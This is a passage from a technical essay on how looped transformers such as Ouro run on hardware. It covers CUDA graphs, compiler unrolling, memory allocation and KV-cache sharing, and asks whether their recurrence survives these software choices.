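A requirement that nothing be copied at all would be too strict. Off-chip GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Reading a bit disturbs the charge, so the memory chip has to write the value back. Even a weight that never changes its address is in this sense a fresh copy after each read. The cell and its role in the computation stay the same, and that is also enough for Ouro's off-chip weights to count as the same weights.

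On the algorithm view, this copying doesn't matter as long as the numbers are right, because each pass would treat a given state the same way whether its weights came from off-chip memory, the L2 cache or a register. Rounding does matter because it changes the numbers. To keep their matrix on an H100, Qiang and colleagues used rounding that changed the products of $W$ and $u_k$ by about 0.26%, although the large model accepted about as many of the head's proposals as before. On this view, the rounding slightly changed the rule, but keeping the weights on the chip did not.

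If recurrence requires physical feedback, reading the weights repeatedly doesn't provide it, because the SMs never write anything back to the weights during a run. Keeping the weights resident shortens the path from the weights to the SMs but doesn't create a path back.

Persistent kernels also bring the hardware a little closer to physical feedback than a series of separate kernels does. In the resident version of the serial head, all the participating SMs stay active from the first step to the last, and the result from each one can affect what all the others do next, though each must still wait for the others before it continues. This exchange comes from how the programmer organised the kernel and does not require a loop in the model. Qiang and colleagues mention MPK, a compiler that schedules a neural network's operations inside persistent kernels. An ordinary transformer run this way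 would also keep the SMs active and exchanging results from layer to layer, even though no two of its layers share weights.

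## What runs the loop: host launches, recorded graphs and compiler unrolling

Unless a single persistent kernel contains all of Ouro's passes, something has to launch each pass's kernels in turn. In the simplest setup, a Python loop on the host does this. Engineers often replace it with something faster, such as a program with the passes written out, a recording of the launches, or a loop that runs on the GPU itself. The weights can stay the same in every case, so looking for Ouro's recurrence in the program that runs it will give different results depending on the software settings.

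### A loop on the host

Researchers write many language models in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. In its default mode, PyTorch launches the kernels for each operation as the Python program reaches it. For the toy block, the program would amount to this:

```
w, b = 0.5, 1
h = 0
repeat 4 times:
    h = w * h + b
```

On each pass, the host launches the same kernels with the same two weights and the latest state. The loop runs on the CPU, but a reply in the forum thread *From Tensorflow to Pytorch (while_loop)* points out that the CPU doesn't need to communicate with the GPU between steps unless the program has to read a result. The host can therefore queue the launches for all four passes before the first pass has finished. The GPU runs them in order, so each pass still gets the state it needs.

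The host therefore has a smaller part in the recurrence than the Python code suggests. It counts to four and sends launches, while the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75 go from one pass to the next through the GPU's memory and never reach the CPU.

A program for Ouro has one loop inside another:

```
repeat 4 times:
    for each of the 24 layers:
        h = layer(h)
```

An ordinary transformer with 96 different layers needs only the inner loop, with 96 layers instead of 24. It also launches the same kernels repeatedly, because its layers have the same shape and perform the same operations. Only the arguments that the host sends with each launch change from layer to layer, and these are mostly the memory addresses of the kernel's weights and input.

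A log of the launches makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the toy's kernel is called `step`, and each pair of weights takes up 8 bytes, starting at address 100. The table gives the weight address that the host sends with each launch of `step`:

| Launch | Looped toy | Untied toy | Toy with four different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 100 | 116 | 116 |
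| 4 | 100 | 124 | 124 |

The looped toy stands out because its weight address repeats. But the untied toy and the toy with four different pairs have identical logs, although only the untied toy computes the same function as the looped one. To tell them apart, we would have to read the numbers stored at the addresses. So a launch log can show whether a model reuses the memory cells that hold its weights, which is what matters on the component view. On the algorithm view, what matters is whether the model applies the same rule on every pass, and we can't always tell that from the log.

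Ouro's launches don't repeat exactly either. Its KV cache has separate entries for each pass, so the attention kernels need different cache addresses each time.

### From 504 launches to 17

The host takes some time to launch each kernel. If kernels finish faster than the host can launch new ones, the GPU waits. This is a particular risk for Ouro, since each token needs 96 layer executions, each with several kernels.

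Zhou and colleagues' serving system for Ouro-1.4B originally used 504 host launches per decode step. They reduced this to 17 with two changes, which affected the GPU's work in different ways.

The first change was to fuse kernels. Attention had needed up to four kernels for each layer in each pass: one for the tokens kept at full precision, one to help decide how precisely to read the older tokens, one to read them, and one to merge the results. Zhou and colleagues combined these into a single kernel, which took the same GPU time to within 2%. This cut the number of launches to 332 and also reduced the number of kernels the GPU ran.

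The second change was to record the whole decode step as a CUDA graph, a set of GPU operations and their dependencies that the host can replay with one launch. According to NVIDIA's *Enabling Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Device Graph Launch*, knowing the whole workflow in advance also lets the driver, the software that controls the GPU, apply optimisations. For Ouro, the graph contains all 96 attention launches, and the total fell from 332 to 17.

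But 17 is only the number of times the host has to act. The GPU still runs 96 attention kernels per token, one for each layer in each pass. Some work also stays outside the graph, such as compressing groups of cached tokens once they are old enough. The system does this just before each replay because the tokens due for compression change from step to step.

These figures are for the version that uses the least memory. Another version, which reads fewer bytes but stores more, went from 504 launches to 337 and then to 26. With a single request, fusing and recording together made the two versions 7 to 19% faster. At peak throughput, when the GPU was serving many requests at once, the gain was 0.5 to 2.5%, probably because larger batches keep the GPU busy for longer after each launch.

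Software usually makes a CUDA graph by running the program once in a recording mode. If the program contains the toy's loop, the host runs the loop four times, and each iteration adds a kernel to the graph. The finished graph has four kernels in a row and no loop. It also contains the addresses that the host sent with each launch, so the buffers have to stay in the same places for later replays. For Ouro, the weight addresses of layer 7 appear in the graph four times, once for each pass.

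The host still runs a loop outside the graph, replaying the graph for each new token. An ordinary transformer served this way has the same loop.

### Compilers that write the passes out

A compiler can remove the loop even earlier, before any kernel has run. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, traces the Python program to find out which operations it performs and then optimises them. PyTorch's *Control Flow Operators* (2026) explains that the compiler unrolls any loops that it meets in the process, meaning that it replaces each loop by its repeated steps written out in sequence. The toy becomes:

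```
w, b = 0.5, 1
h0 = 0
h1 = w * h0 + b
h2 = w * h1 + b
h3 = w * h2 + b
h4 = w * h3 + b
```

JAX, another Python library for numerical computing, does the same. An example in JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* doubles a number three times in a Python loop. When JAX compiles the function, it follows the loop to the end and produces a program with three doublings.

The compiler unrolls loops because its main internal format can represent only straight sequences of operations, as the PyTorch developer ezyang explains in *So you want to control flow in PT2*. Straight sequences are also easier to optimise. For instance, once the loop is unrolled, the compiler may be able to fuse the last operation of one pass with the first operation of the next.

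According to PyTorch, an unrolled program grows in proportion to the number of iterations, "even though each iteration does the same thing". Ouro's 24 layers become 96 sections of code, which take more time and memory to compile.

Huginn also lets users choose the number of passes, which is a problem because a written-out program works for only one number. PyTorch therefore adds a guard, which checks at run time that the number of iterations matches the one the compiler assumed. If someone asks for 40 passes instead of 32, the check fails and PyTorch compiles another program. ezyang notes that a loop with anywhere from 1 to 32 iterations can produce 32 separate programs. PyTorch then picks the one that matches the request.

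Engineers can avoid this by compiling only the block and leaving the loop in Python. ezyang recommends this approach because it's simple and works with any kind of loop, but it prevents the compiler from optimising across loop iterations.

Compilers also unroll an ordinary transformer's loop over its layers, so none of this is specific to looped models. After compilation, Ouro and an ordinary transformer with 96 different layers are both sequences of 96 similar sections. The difference is that Ouro's program returns to layer 1's weights after every 24 sections, while each section of the ordinary transformer's program has its own weights.

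### Operators that keep the loop

Programmers can keep the loop in the compiled program by using a loop operator instead of a Python loop. They give the operator a function for the loop body and, depending on the operator, either a condition for continuing or a number of repetitions. The compiled program then contains the body only once.

PyTorch has two such operators, `while_loop` and `scan`. PyTorch's *Control Flow* (2026) shows that the export tool, which prepares models for use outside Python, keeps a `while_loop` as a loop, with its condition and body as two smaller programs inside the main one. But both operators are still prototypes. `while_loop` doesn't support training yet, and PyTorch may miscompile `scan`, according to the documentation. Someone training a looped transformer in PyTorch today therefore has good reason to use a Python loop and let the compiler unroll it.

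JAX's loop operators are more established. Its `scan` turns into a single "While" operation in XLA, the compiler that JAX relies on. But this loop may not survive either. JAX lets programmers set an `unroll` option for `scan`, which determines how many iterations the program writes out within each trip round the loop. With the option set to 2, the toy becomes:

```
repeat 2 times:
    h = w * h + b
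    h = w * h + b
```

XLA can also unroll loops by itself. According to OpenXLA, the project that maintains the compiler, XLA unrolls while-loops on GPUs by a factor of two at optimisation level O1 and above. This can reduce copying and help the GPU compute while it communicates with other GPUs. NVIDIA's *Tips for High-Performance LLMs with JAX and XLA* also lists a setting called `FULL_UNROLL`, so a programmer could deliberately keep the loop in JAX and still have XLA remove it during compilation. The same guide notes that JAX uses CUDA graphs by default, so the kernels may also become part of a recorded graph.

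A loop that survives compilation can still run as a sequence of kernel launches rather than as one kernel. The blog post *A 67x speedup by understanding what happens between your kernels* describes a JAX program in which XLA generated separate kernels for the operations inside a loop, each with its own launch overhead.

A compiled program can contain a real loop even if the model isn't looped. PyTorch's *Guide for using scan and scan_layers* describes a tool for ordinary transformers whose layers all have the same structure. The tool compiles the first layer, then runs that compiled code for each layer in turn, using that layer's own weights. In a test with 50 layers on a TPU, Google's AI chip, this cut the longest compilation from 63 seconds to 19.

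To save compilation time, `scan_layers` does much the same thing as the function $g(i, h)$, which made any deep network look like one repeated function.

### Loops on the GPU itself

A CUDA graph can also contain a loop. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes* describes a WHILE node, which holds a smaller graph and repeats it while a stored value is nonzero. A kernel can change that value while the graph runs. In NVIDIA's example, the value depends on a counter that starts at 10 and that a kernel lowers by one on each repetition. If the counter started at 4 and the smaller graph contained one pass of Ouro, the host could start all four passes with one launch and do nothing between them.

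When the number of loops depends on the input, as it can in Ouro with its learned gate, the program must decide at run time when to stop. A kernel can make that decision through a WHILE node, or the host can make it after reading a result back from the GPU.

A WHILE node suits a looped model better than an ordinary transformer because the smaller graph it repeats contains fixed weight addresses, and a looped model needs the same addresses on each repetition. An ordinary transformer would need an extra mechanism, such as kernels that use a counter to look up the current layer's weights. But Ouro's attention kernels would need a counter too, to find the part of the KV cache that belongs to the current pass.

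Whether the GPU or the host runs the loop can depend on the age of the graphics card. Genesis Embodied AI's *CUDA Graph* documents a Python tool that lets programmers write the loop once and automatically selects how to run it. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation and later, the loop becomes a WHILE node and runs entirely on the GPU, while on older NVIDIA cards the host runs it. The source code and results are the same in both cases.

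### Kernel looping adds a loop to an ordinary model

*Kernel Looping* (Koeplinger, Sheeley and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique whose main example, despite its name, is Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary, non-looped transformer with 32 layers that each have their own weights. The researchers work at SambaNova, and the technique runs on the company's SN40L chip rather than on GPUs.

The SN40L is a dataflow chip. Its compiler spreads the operations of a program over the chip's many units, so that results can stream from one unit to the next without a new kernel for each operation. This makes it possible to run a whole transformer layer as one kernel. On a GPU, the same layer took ten kernels in the researchers' measurements. Each system also needs three more calls per token, to look up the input token, score the vocabulary and choose the next token:

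| System | Kernel calls for the 32 layers | Kernel calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 GPUs | 320 | 323 |
| SN40L, one kernel per layer | 32 | 35 |
| SN40L with kernel looping | 1 | 4 |

Even with only 35 calls, the SN40L spent over 30% of its time waiting at the end of one kernel before it could start the next. The 32 layer calls all used the same kernel, and each call's output was the next call's input. Koeplinger and colleagues therefore wrote a compiler that finds such chains and replaces each one with a single call to a kernel that contains a loop. The chip no longer stops between layers, so it can keep reading weights from memory while it computes. This made token generation up to 2.2 times as fast on the same chip, across a range of models.

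The hardware runs this loop 32 times for each token, but Llama applies different weights each time, so the loop doesn't make it a looped transformer. The compiler can create the loop simply because Llama's layers are similar.

Whether a model loops therefore doesn't determine whether the program that runs it contains a loop. `torch.compile` unrolls a model that repeats its weights into a program without a loop, while the SambaNova compiler produces a program with a loop from a model that never repeats its weights within a token.

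### Four things people call unrolling

Engineers use the word "unrolling" for several different changes, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Someone might hear, for example, that a compiler has unrolled Ouro and conclude that Ouro is now just a 96-layer network with 96 sets of weights. Here is what each change would do to the toy:

| What gets written out | Result for the toy | Pairs of weights in memory |
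|---|---|---|
| The control flow | four lines of code instead of "repeat 4 times" | 1 |
| The list of kernels | a CUDA graph with four kernels in a row | 1 |
| The instructions inside a kernel | several arithmetic instructions in a row before the kernel checks a loop counter | 1 |
| The weights | four steps, each with its own 0.5 and its own 1 | 4 |

When a compiler unrolls a loop inside a kernel, the loop usually does arithmetic within a single pass of the model. For example, a kernel that multiplies a matrix by the hidden state loops over thousands of numbers. If the compiler writes out four multiplications for each trip round this loop, the kernel spends less time updating and checking its counter. Compilers do this for all kinds of programs, including ordinary transformers. If a persistent kernel contained all of a model's passes, a compiler could unroll the loop over passes in the same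 way, and the passes would still use one set of weights.

Unrolling in space means copying the weights, which turns Ouro into the untied copy. No other change unties the model, and the others can be combined. A compiler can write out Ouro's passes, use kernels that contain repeated instructions, and record the launches in a CUDA graph, and layer 7 will still have one set of weights at one set of addresses.

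Weights could most easily be copied by accident during export, when a tool saves the model as a file for another program to run. If the exported program keeps the loop, as PyTorch's `while_loop` does, the body appears only once, so the tool has no separate passes to give separate weights. A written-out program is riskier because it refers to each weight matrix four times, and the tool might store a copy for each reference instead of one matrix that all four share. Testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal the copying, since the outputs would be the same either way, but the file size would, since Ouro's layers would take up four times as much space.

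An accidental copy would matter most if someone trained the exported model further. Unless the training software kept the four copies of each weight equal, they would receive different updates and diverge, and the model would no longer be a looped transformer in any sense.

### Looped on Monday, unrolled on Tuesday

A company could serve Ouro from a plain Python loop on Monday, then turn on the compiler overnight and record the result as a CUDA graph, so that on Tuesday the passes run from a written-out list. The weights would be at the same addresses, and users would get the same answers. Would the model still be recurrent?

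In practice, the answers might differ slightly because compilers can reorder arithmetic operations, which affects rounding. When Zhou and colleagues replayed their decode step from a graph, the error from their cache compression stayed within 4% of its value without the graph. Small differences like this can occur with any model, looped or not, so the example can leave them out.

On the algorithm view, the overnight change is unimportant, because each written-out pass on Tuesday would treat a given state exactly as Monday's loop would have. A fifth pass would now fail the guard and make the user wait for the compiler, but that is a poor reason to say that Monday's and Tuesday's versions differ in recurrence.

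The software described here makes it even harder to argue that the program that actually runs fixes the algorithm, and that Ouro therefore loses its recurrence when its loop is unrolled. That view implies that Llama becomes recurrent within each token when it runs on an SN40L with kernel looping, even though its layers all have different weights. It also has trouble with XLA's factor-of-two unrolling, which would have Ouro go round a loop twice with two passes written out inside it. It isn't clear whether that program would count as fully recurrent or only half as recurrent.

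Executed loops matter in practice because they affect compilation time, program size and launch overhead. Using "loop" in this sense is reasonable, but it describes the software that runs a model, not the model itself.

On the component view, Ouro is as recurrent on Tuesday as it was on Monday, because on both days the GPU reads layer 7's weights from the same memory addresses four times per token. Those addresses appear in the CUDA graph once for each pass. The answer would be different if the engineer had used an export tool that copied the weights, even if the tool had labelled the four passes as repetitions of one block.

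With a fixed number of passes, neither launch method makes the CPU and the GPU constrain each other from one pass to the next. The change of method might seem to matter only on the physical view, because it changes what the hardware does. The CPU sends a stream of launches for every token on Monday and only a few on Tuesday. On both days, influence within a token runs only from the CPU to the GPU, and nothing about the hidden state has to come back until the GPU has finished with the token.

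A WHILE node comes a little closer to physical feedback. The GPU checks a value that a kernel has set and, depending on that value, launches the kernels that will set it again. This is a causal cycle within the chip, which Monday's setup lacked. But the cycle carries only an instruction to continue or stop, and each part waits for the other to finish, as the shift workers did, so the strictest version of the view still rules it out. Under integrated information theory, the wiring is what matters, and the engineer didn't change it. An ordinary transformer could also run its layers from a WHILE node, using a counter to find each layer's weights, and it would have the same cycle.

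## Where the state is kept: overwritten buffers and stored caches

Whatever program launches Ouro's passes, each pass must store its result where the next can read it. It can write the new state over the old one or put it in fresh memory. The allocator, the part of the software that assigns memory addresses, usually determines which happens, and the choice has little to do with the model. Overwriting still looks like a physical kind of recurrence, because the same memory holds successive states, each computed from the last.

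### How software picks an address

PyTorch uses a caching allocator. It gets a large piece of memory from the GPU's driver and divides it into blocks, one for each array the program creates. When the program no longer refers to an array, PyTorch marks the block as free but keeps it, because returning memory to the driver can force the host to wait for the GPU. The next array of a suitable size can reuse the block.

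Suppose the toy's kernel reads one state and writes the next. During pass 1 the old state is still in use, so the new one needs a different address. After pass 1 nothing refers to the old state, so its block becomes free and pass 2 can write there. The states therefore alternate between two addresses. This is safe even when the host queues all four launches in advance, because the GPU runs them in order and pass 1 finishes reading the old block before pass 2 writes to it.

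A programmer can also request an in-place operation, which writes the result over its input and needs only one address. Or the program might add each state to a list, perhaps to plot them later. All the states then stay in use and each needs its own address. The table shows where each pass writes its result, using simplified addresses and leaving out the starting state:

| Pass | State | One address | Two alternating addresses | Four addresses |
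|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 200 | 204 | 204 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 200 | 200 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 200 | 204 | 212 |
| Left in memory at the end | | 1.875 | 1.75 and 1.875 | all four |

The values are the same in all three layouts because each pass reads the latest state before anything overwrites it.

Real layers can't do every step in place. In a matrix multiplication, each of Ouro's 2,048 outputs depends on all 2,048 inputs. A thread block that wrote its results over the input could erase numbers that other thread blocks hadn't read yet, so these kernels write to a separate buffer. But when a layer adds a correction to the hidden state, each new number depends only on the numbers in the same position, so that step can overwrite the old state.

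XLA can assign addresses before the program runs. It works out when the program writes and last reads each value, and two values can share a buffer if the program has finished with one before it writes the other. In a While loop, the state that enters the body and the state that leaves it must occupy the same buffer, so that the same compiled body can run again. If the body still needs the old state while it writes the new one, XLA adds a copy. Unrolling the loop so that each iteration contains two passes can remove that copy, because the first pass can write to a second buffer and the second pass can write back to the first.

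A CUDA graph preserves whatever memory layout the program used during recording, since every replay uses the same addresses. PyTorch therefore reserves a private memory pool for the recording, and the program copies new input into the recorded input buffer before each replay. Zhou and colleagues could replay Ouro's whole decode step as one graph because every buffer their attention kernel reads has a fixed address. These buffers include 96 descriptors, one for each layer in each pass, each recording the location of that layer's KV cache for that pass.

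None of these rules depends on looping, so the software can also alternate between two buffers throughout an ordinary transformer with 96 different layers.

### Where an overwritten state physically sits

A state can physically be in the L2 cache even though its buffer's address belongs to off-chip memory. A kernel's output goes to the cache first, and the next kernel can read it there. The cache has to write the data to off-chip memory only to make room for other data. If the program overwrites the buffer before then, the old state never reaches off-chip memory.

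*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes this behaviour in a model that predicts GPU energy use. The model steps through a program's kernels in launch order and tracks which buffers are still in a cache of limited size. The researchers compared its predictions with hardware counters in 99 runs on A100 GPUs, covering prompt processing, token generation and training. The average error was 3.0% for bytes moved through the L2 cache and 5.3% for off-chip traffic.

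Simpler assumptions about the cache gave larger errors for off-chip traffic. Assuming that it started empty at every kernel doubled the error to 10.6%, and assuming that it had unlimited space raised the error to 43.5%. This is good evidence that data carry over from one kernel to the next. However, the counters measured total traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how often a particular hidden state stays on the chip. The models were also ordinary transformers from the Llama, SmolLM2 and Qwen families.

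These estimates are rough and assume Ouro is running on an RTX PRO 6000, which has a 128 MB cache. When the GPU generates one token for a single request, the hidden state is 4 KB and each attention matrix is about 8 MB, so a result that the next kernel reads is very likely still in the cache. A buffer that goes unused while a whole 100 MB layer passes through the cache may be evicted. When the GPU processes an 8,000-token prompt all at once, the state grows to about 33 MB, which makes writes to off-chip memory more likely.

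Where the layer outputs are stored has very little effect on energy use during token generation. Moving a byte to or from off-chip memory takes about 105 picojoules on an A100, by the figures that Karfakis and colleagues use. At that rate, writing the outputs of all 96 layer executions off-chip would take about 0.00004 joules per token, compared with about 1 joule for reading Ouro's weights on all four passes.

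### Training keeps states that inference can discard

Overwriting is much harder during training. After the model makes its prediction, the training software works backward to find how a small change in each weight would affect the result. To do this, it needs the states that the weights acted on. For the toy's multiplier $w = 0.5$, the calculation is

$$\frac{dh(4)}{dw} = h(3) + w\,h(2) + w^2 h(1) + w^3 h(0) = 1.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 2.75$$

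If every pass had written to the same address, the software would read 1.875 each time it needed an earlier state, and the answer would be about 3.52. PyTorch normally prevents this by raising an error when an in-place operation has changed a value that the backward calculation needs.

Engineers can save memory by keeping only some of the states and recomputing the rest. In the toy, the software could keep $h(0)$ and $h(2)$, then run passes 1 and 3 again when it needs $h(1)$ and $h(3)$. Recomputing takes extra time and energy. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a training run of Llama 3 70B on 64 GPUs and predicted that doubling each GPU's memory capacity would save 28% of the energy per token, partly by making recomputation unnecessary.

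Since looped and ordinary models of the same depth produce equally many states, looping saves little memory here. Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, trained both kinds at three sizes on eight H100s:

| Size of the ordinary model | Looped model's share of its layer weights | Peak memory per GPU, ordinary | Peak memory per GPU, looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 million parameters | 40% | 38 GiB | 38 GiB |
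| 374 million | 58% | 26 GiB | 26 GiB |
| 778 million | 67% | 38 GiB | 37 GiB |

They explain that intermediate results took up most of the memory. Splitting the weights across the eight GPUs also reduced the saving on each one. A larger model on fewer GPUs might benefit more.

The new model that Ouyang and colleagues propose, Loopback, needs its earlier results even during inference. The toy's four passes change its state by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and an ordinary looped model needs only the running total. Loopback keeps the change made by each layer inside the loop as a separate item. After each of these layers, it forms the next state from the loop's original input and a weighted sum of all the changes so far:

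$$h_{s+1} = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{s} c_{s,i}\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change made by the $i$-th layer execution, and $c_{s,i}$ is its weight at step $s$. The model sets the weights anew at every step, based partly on what the changes contain. A change that had a small weight at one step can therefore have a larger weight later, which would be impossible if the model kept only the total of the changes.

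Storing this history takes extra memory. At the middle size, Loopback's peak memory when processing eight prompts of 4,096 tokens was 3.0 GiB, compared with 2.1 GiB for the ordinary transformer. The history lasts only until the end of the forward pass, so it does not build up from token to token. Loopback's algorithm requires keeping old results, whereas keeping them in the toy was only a choice of memory layout.

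### Does overwriting make a loop physical?

Someone who holds the physical view might think the difference between the toy's layouts matters. With one address, influence runs from address 200 to an SM and back. With four, it runs from 200 to 204, then to 208 and 212, and never returns to an earlier address. The second layout resembles a network unrolled in space, so perhaps only the first has feedback.

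If that were right, adding a line of code that saves the states for plotting would remove the feedback. A model could also have feedback when it answers questions and lose it during training. People who hold the physical view already accept that recurrence depends on the hardware, so they might accept these consequences too.

The comparison with an ordinary transformer is harder to answer. If its layers all write to the same buffer, influence follows the same circle between the buffer and the SMs, although each layer runs only once per token. The four-address layout also has this circle if we trace it through the SMs instead of the memory, since the same SMs can process every pass. The strictest version of the view rules out both layouts anyway, because a buffer and the SMs act alternately.

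The component view is more interesting here because reusing the state's memory has physical consequences. Ignoring the cache, suppose a memory cell at address 200 is permanently faulty and damages whatever the program stores there. The fault directly damages all four states in the one-address layout, two in the alternating layout, and one in the four-address layout.

By contrast, if a single accidental change turns $h(2)$ from 1.5 to 2.5 just before pass 3 reads it, the last two passes give 2.25 and 2.125 in every layout. The error spreads whether or not the passes share an address, because each pass uses the previous result.

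A faulty memory cell in a reused state buffer would also damage one layer's output after another in an ordinary transformer. So the fault, unlike a changed weight, doesn't point to a component specific to looping.

On the algorithm view, the three layouts run the same algorithm because each pass would treat any given state the same way. The layouts differ only in the addresses the allocator assigns, so the toy is as recurrent with four addresses as with one. Loopback differs because a program that discarded its separate changes could no longer compute the same function.

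### What each pass leaves behind

Even when a program overwrites the hidden state, the KV cache keeps a record of the pass. In Ouro, each token's keys and values take up 768 KiB, 192 times the size of its 4 KiB hidden state, and they normally stay in the cache while the model generates the rest of the text.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, formalise the rule that each pass reads only the cache entries that the same pass wrote, and add that an entry is fixed once the model has written it. So for a given token, one pass influences the next through the hidden state, which the program can overwrite. Between tokens, a pass influences later runs of the same pass through the cache, which the program keeps.

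Zhou and Lu use this rule to prove that a looped transformer can do several steps of a computation for each token it writes. They start with an ordinary transformer that simulates a simple computer by writing one token per step. A looped version with $L$ passes does $L$ steps per token, which reduces both the number of tokens written and the length of text it must look back over by a factor of $L$.

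With four passes per token, numbered 0 to 3, pass $l$ of token $i$ handles step $4i + l$, so pass 3 of token 10 handles step 43. It can read the value stored for step 35, which is in the record of pass 3 of token 8, but not the value for step 34, which is in the record of pass 2. Zhou and Lu therefore arrange the simulated computer's memory so that each value is needed a multiple of four steps after it is stored.

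This design requires the separate records because each holds different intermediate results. However, it is a mathematical construction, with weights chosen by hand and a cache that already contains the right starting values. Zhou and Lu did not test whether trained models use their caches this way.

Ordinary transformers also store a separate key and value for each layer. One with 96 layers and the same dimensions as Ouro would also use 768 KiB per token. Ouyang and colleagues likewise calculate identical cache sizes for their looped and ordinary models of equal depth. The size of the cache depends on how many layers the model runs, whether or not they share weights.

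Looped models can still need much more cache memory than ordinary models of similar ability. *FlashLoop* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that, for a 32,000-token prompt, Ouro-2.6B needs a 48 GiB cache and Llama 3.1 8B needs 4 GiB. Looping accounts for a factor of four in this twelvefold difference, and other design differences account for the remaining factor of three.

### Sharing and shrinking the records

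Yang and Liu's FlashLoop reduces the cache by updating fewer tokens in the later passes, when little changes. In Ouro-1.4B, it processes every prompt token in the first two passes. In pass 3 it updates only the 25% of tokens whose states changed most, and in pass 4 only 10%. The other tokens keep their previous states and cache entries, so the cache has about 2.35 entries per layer for each prompt token instead of 4.

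FlashLoop also stores the later entries as differences from earlier ones. If the toy's states were cache entries, FlashLoop would store 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 instead of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Small differences are easier to store accurately with few bits, and FlashLoop uses 4 bits per number instead of 16. It saves computation in later passes by updating only the most important part of the attention calculation.

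Across four Ouro models and Huginn, these steps reduced the cache's peak size by a factor of 5.2 to 6.1 and made the models 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Average accuracy on five benchmarks changed by −0.88 to +0.37 percentage points.

The results were less encouraging on longer texts. When Zhou and colleagues ran FlashLoop's code on RULER-16K, which tests whether a model can find and follow information in texts of 16,000 tokens, the score fell by 12.75 points. Most of the loss came from tasks that required following variables or finding one fact among similar distractors. Zhou and colleagues suspect the incomplete attention updates, because storing differences did no harm in their own earlier test. FlashLoop competes with their method, but Yang and Liu's results also show a slight sign of the problem. With FlashLoop, accuracy on long texts with several planted facts fell from 9.2% to 7.5%, although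 accuracy on texts with a single planted fact rose slightly.

For each layer in each pass, Zhou and colleagues' method, LoopKV, either stores the keys and values with 4 or 2 bits per number or discards them and uses the final pass's record instead. The first 32 tokens and the most recent 256 or so keep their own full-precision entries. The version that saves the most memory discards 26 of the 72 records from the first three passes, 20 of them from pass 3. It needs 155 KiB per token instead of 768.

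Sharing every record with the final pass would be simpler, but can be disastrous. These are Zhou and colleagues' scores for Ouro-1.4B:

| Cache | RULER-16K | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records at full precision | 71.44 | 84.5 | 76.6 |
| LoopKV, memory-saving version | 72.12 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| All passes read the final pass's record | 4.14 | 47.0 | 76.8 |

The last row shows how full sharing could seem harmless. The score barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with fairly short solutions. Ouro's developers had reported losses of at most 2 points from using only the final record. The damage appeared when the model had to read long prompts or, on MATH500, write long solutions.

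Sharing works better in later passes. Replacing one layer's record in pass 1 changed about four times as many predictions as doing so in pass 3. Using the final record for pass 3 alone lowered the MATH500 score by only 1 point. This makes sense if the states change less with each pass, since pass 3's record should then resemble pass 4's more closely than pass 1's does.

Sharing a record saves space but doesn't reduce reading, because passes 3 and 4 each still have to read it. Other methods reduce reading by skipping parts of the cache that seem unimportant. Zhou and colleagues found that this is riskier in looped models. Skipping in all four of Ouro's passes at once did 1.8 times the total damage from skipping in each pass separately. In ordinary Qwen models, the same ratio for four groups of layers was at most 1.17.

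They explain the difference by comparing the errors directly. A reused layer tends to repeat the same error, as it does with rounded weights, and the repeats reinforce each other. The errors from passes 3 and 4 had a cosine similarity of 0.82, whereas those from adjacent layers within a pass had a similarity of only 0.06. This is a real difference between looped and ordinary models, but it comes from the equal weights, so Ouro's untied copy would produce the same errors.

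Sharing the final record also changes how information moves through the model. With separate records, a pass can use what earlier tokens produced in the same pass but not what they produced in later passes. If pass 1 reads the final pass's record, earlier tokens' results from pass 4 can influence the first pass of a new token. The memory-saving version of LoopKV has a similar path, mostly from pass 4 back to pass 3, but only for tokens too old for the recent window. FlashLoop has no such path because its later passes reuse records from earlier ones.

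Ouro was trained to use separate records, so its poor scores with full sharing don't show that sharing is harmful in itself. According to Zhou and colleagues, NVIDIA trained a looped model called Dory-4B to use the final pass's record in every pass, and it scores 93.5 on RULER-16K and 91.5 on MATH500. Without a comparison with the same model trained to use separate records, we can't tell whether sharing helped or hurt, but it didn't prevent good results.

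On the algorithm view, this matters much more than the choice of buffer. Ordinarily, only the chosen token, about 16 bits of information, returns from the end of Ouro's computation to the beginning. Full sharing would add 192 KiB of keys and values per token. An ordinary transformer could have a similar path if its designers let early layers read what later layers had stored for previous tokens. The path is therefore not unique to looped models, but an engineer could make this change to the algorithm just to save memory.

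## One weight read serving many passes

In a decode step for a single request, the GPU uses each of Ouro's weights once per fetch. Serving software can share each fetch among several states that need the same weights at the same time. The states might belong to different users, to users at different passes, or, in a model designed for it, to different passes of one request.

### Many users, one read

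Suppose three people are using the toy block, with current states 0, 10 and 4. A kernel can read the weights 0.5 and 1 once and compute all three next states, which are 1, 6 and 3. This is ordinary batching. The single read advances three separate recurrences, whose states never affect one another.

By the fitted formula, Ouro-1.4B spends about 7.8 ms per decode step reading weights, or about 1 ms per request in a batch of eight. The caches limit the batch size, since fewer than 16 requests of 8,000 tokens fit on a 96 GB card. With Zhou and colleagues' memory-saving cache, the card met its response-time targets at eight times the original request rate.

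An ordinary transformer also batches requests this way, but they must all be at the same layer to share a weight read. A looped model can relax that condition.

### Users at different passes

Suppose one person's toy state is 1.5 and ready for pass 3, while another's is 10 and ready for pass 1. Both passes use the same weights, so one kernel can compute 1.75 and 6 together. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (Bae, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) calls this continuous depth-wise batching and gives the example of a model with three stages and room for 32 requests. Sixteen requests start, and 32 more arrive one stage later. In an ordinary transformer, the new requests would wait until the first group had finished all three stages. In a looped model, 16 of them can fill the empty places immediately, because their first stage uses the same weights as the first group's second stage.

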